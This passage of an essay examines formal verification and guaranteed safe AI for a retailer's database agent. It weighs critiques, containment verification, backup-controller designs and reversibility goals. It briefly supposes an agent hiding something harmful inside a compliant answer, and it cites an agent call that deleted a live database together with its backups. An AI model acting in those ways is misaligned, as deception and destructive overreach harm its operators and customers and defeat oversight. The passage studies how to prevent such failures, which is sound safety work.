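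For the retailer, the world model might cover the database, the tools and the customers, and the specification might be that no record disappears permanently unless its owner has asked for that. The model can allow for any customer ordering at any time, so it doesn't have to predict when Maria Lopez will place an order. The verifier then has to check every possibility. It would reject a plan to check for orders and delete the record a minute later, because an order could arrive in between.

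This approach has advantages over test runs. A proof that covers every possible address field covers any text an attacker could put there. A new AI model doesn't necessarily make the world model or the specification out of date, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking each new system to take less work over time. Outsiders can also read the assumptions and object to them. The paper compares this to nuclear treaties, which countries could agree on partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Most importantly, the verifier checks an action before it happens, since a later check is no use if nobody can undo the result.

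The guarantee does weaken if the world model may be wrong. Suppose its probability of being wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier proves that the agent meets the specification for $n$ steps. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should then believe that the agent will meet it in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, its chance of completing a 200-step clean-up without an error is only 82%. Reducing the overall risk to 1 in 100,000 would require an error probability of about 1 in 20 million per step.

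### Objections to guarantees, and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. He cites, for example, the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that it would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature. Software can also compare the model with incoming data and switch to a backup system if they don't match. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and Guaranteed Safe AI requires people to write them down.

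That is a good answer when the model includes the right things but its estimates of them are uncertain. It is less convincing when the model leaves something out. If the model omits the job that deletes hidden rows on Sunday nights, a cautious estimate of everything else won't help, and nothing will look wrong until Sunday.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the formal model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work directly on which threats to worry about. But moving the problem can be worthwhile if the new problem is easier to check. A database engineer can review a list of everything that can delete a row, but no one can review a language model's billions of parameters that way.

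*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises the related worry that an agent's behaviour may pass the verifier under a mistaken model of the world and still be catastrophic. It also objects that verifying one fixed policy doesn't show what policy the agent will have if it continues to learn. These are good reasons to check the agent against a model it didn't supply, and to repeat the check whenever the agent changes.

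Writing the specification may be harder than modelling the database. The rule "Never hide a genuine customer" depends on whether the two Maria Lopez records belong to one person, which the database doesn't record. The co-author's post recommends cautious specifications that forbid some states, even though this also rules out some good actions. For example, a check on synthetic DNA could reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter human cells, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The co-author acknowledges that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend heavily on what individual people do, but expects better results in areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

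An agent might also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. The post's solution is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the agent can only give that answer or decline. This would work for the retailer's exact rule, which produces a single list of rows to hide, but not for "remove the duplicates", which has many acceptable answers.

Other critics rely on impossibility theorems. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on verifiers that holds regardless of their computing power. These results rule out a verifier that recognises every safe system, but the retailer only needs to verify one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* makes this point about an earlier, similar argument.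 A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, even though no method can predict every program. A verifier can reject anything it can't prove safe, though it will then sometimes reject a harmless plan.

The practical objections are stronger. Casper and Mindermann write that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. In the post, the co-author expected AI to help with proofs, and noted that success on one set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has become far better at proofs since then. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would probably help with them, and argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. That objection has held up better than doubts about finding the proofs.

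Guarantees are easier to achieve for the software around an agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that such software keeps an agent within set limits, whether or not the model inside is well behaved. The proof applies to a formal description of the software, not the running code, and leaves out timing and hardware. It covers only properties that the software can check from the agent's actions and the system's state, which could include a ban on deleting rows without a saved copy.

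Dickson also expects any guarantees to last only for short periods. In the post, the co-author responds with a design called the black-box simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller with a simpler backup. The capable controller may act only while the system will stay in states from which the backup can return it to safety, so the verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead. If the next steps would take the system outside those states, the backup takes over.

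In the retailer's case, the agent would be the capable controller and a tested restore program would be the backup. The agent could hide any row that the program can restore, and nobody would have to define a genuine customer. The guarantee would be about reversibility, which brings this version of guaranteed safe AI close to an operational goal. Unlike the reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues, which only estimated the chances of recovery, this version would require a verifier to prove that recovery is possible.

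### Objections to operational goals

Some harm happens before anyone can restore anything. The operator could include a limit on this harm in the goal, such as at most 100 customer-hours without access each month. An agent that locks out 4,000 customers at once would reach that limit in 90 seconds. A time limit on recovery is meaningless for a leaked medical record or a car crash because there is nothing to restore. The operator has to prevent such events or accept some probability that they will happen, so operational goals can't replace bounds on the risk of irreversible harm.

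Harm can also be predictable. A retailer could forecast that 1% of its genuine customers will lose access each month, restore them all within a day and meet its goal every time. The retailer chooses the forecast, but the errors affect its customers. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide which risks a safety specification should allow, and operational goals need a similar limit on the harm a forecast may include.

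Small losses can add up even if each one is within the limit. Suppose an agent makes a million changes a month and gets 0.1% of them wrong. At $20 per repair, the 1,000 errors cost $20,000 a month. If each error also takes half an hour of a customer's time, customers lose 500 hours that don't appear in the retailer's accounts. The errors may also come all at once, for example after a faulty update, and a test that restores one row in ten minutes doesn't show that staff could restore many rows within the limit. The goal therefore needs a cap on total losses, and staff have to practise restoring many rows at once.

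Finally, an undo can make people careless. Suppose a retailer's agent permanently deletes 1,000 customer records, a person checks every deletion beforehand, and one mistake gets through. The retailer then stops checking because it has added an undo that works 90% of the time. Now the agent deletes 20 wrong records in every 1,000, and the undo fails for two of them, so the retailer permanently loses twice as many records by mistake as before.

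The $3/n$ bound applies to restores as well, so showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail takes about 3,000 successful restores in a row. Even then, the result holds only if the agent leaves the backups alone. At PocketOS, a single call deleted both the live database and its backups, and a restore test the day before would probably have passed.
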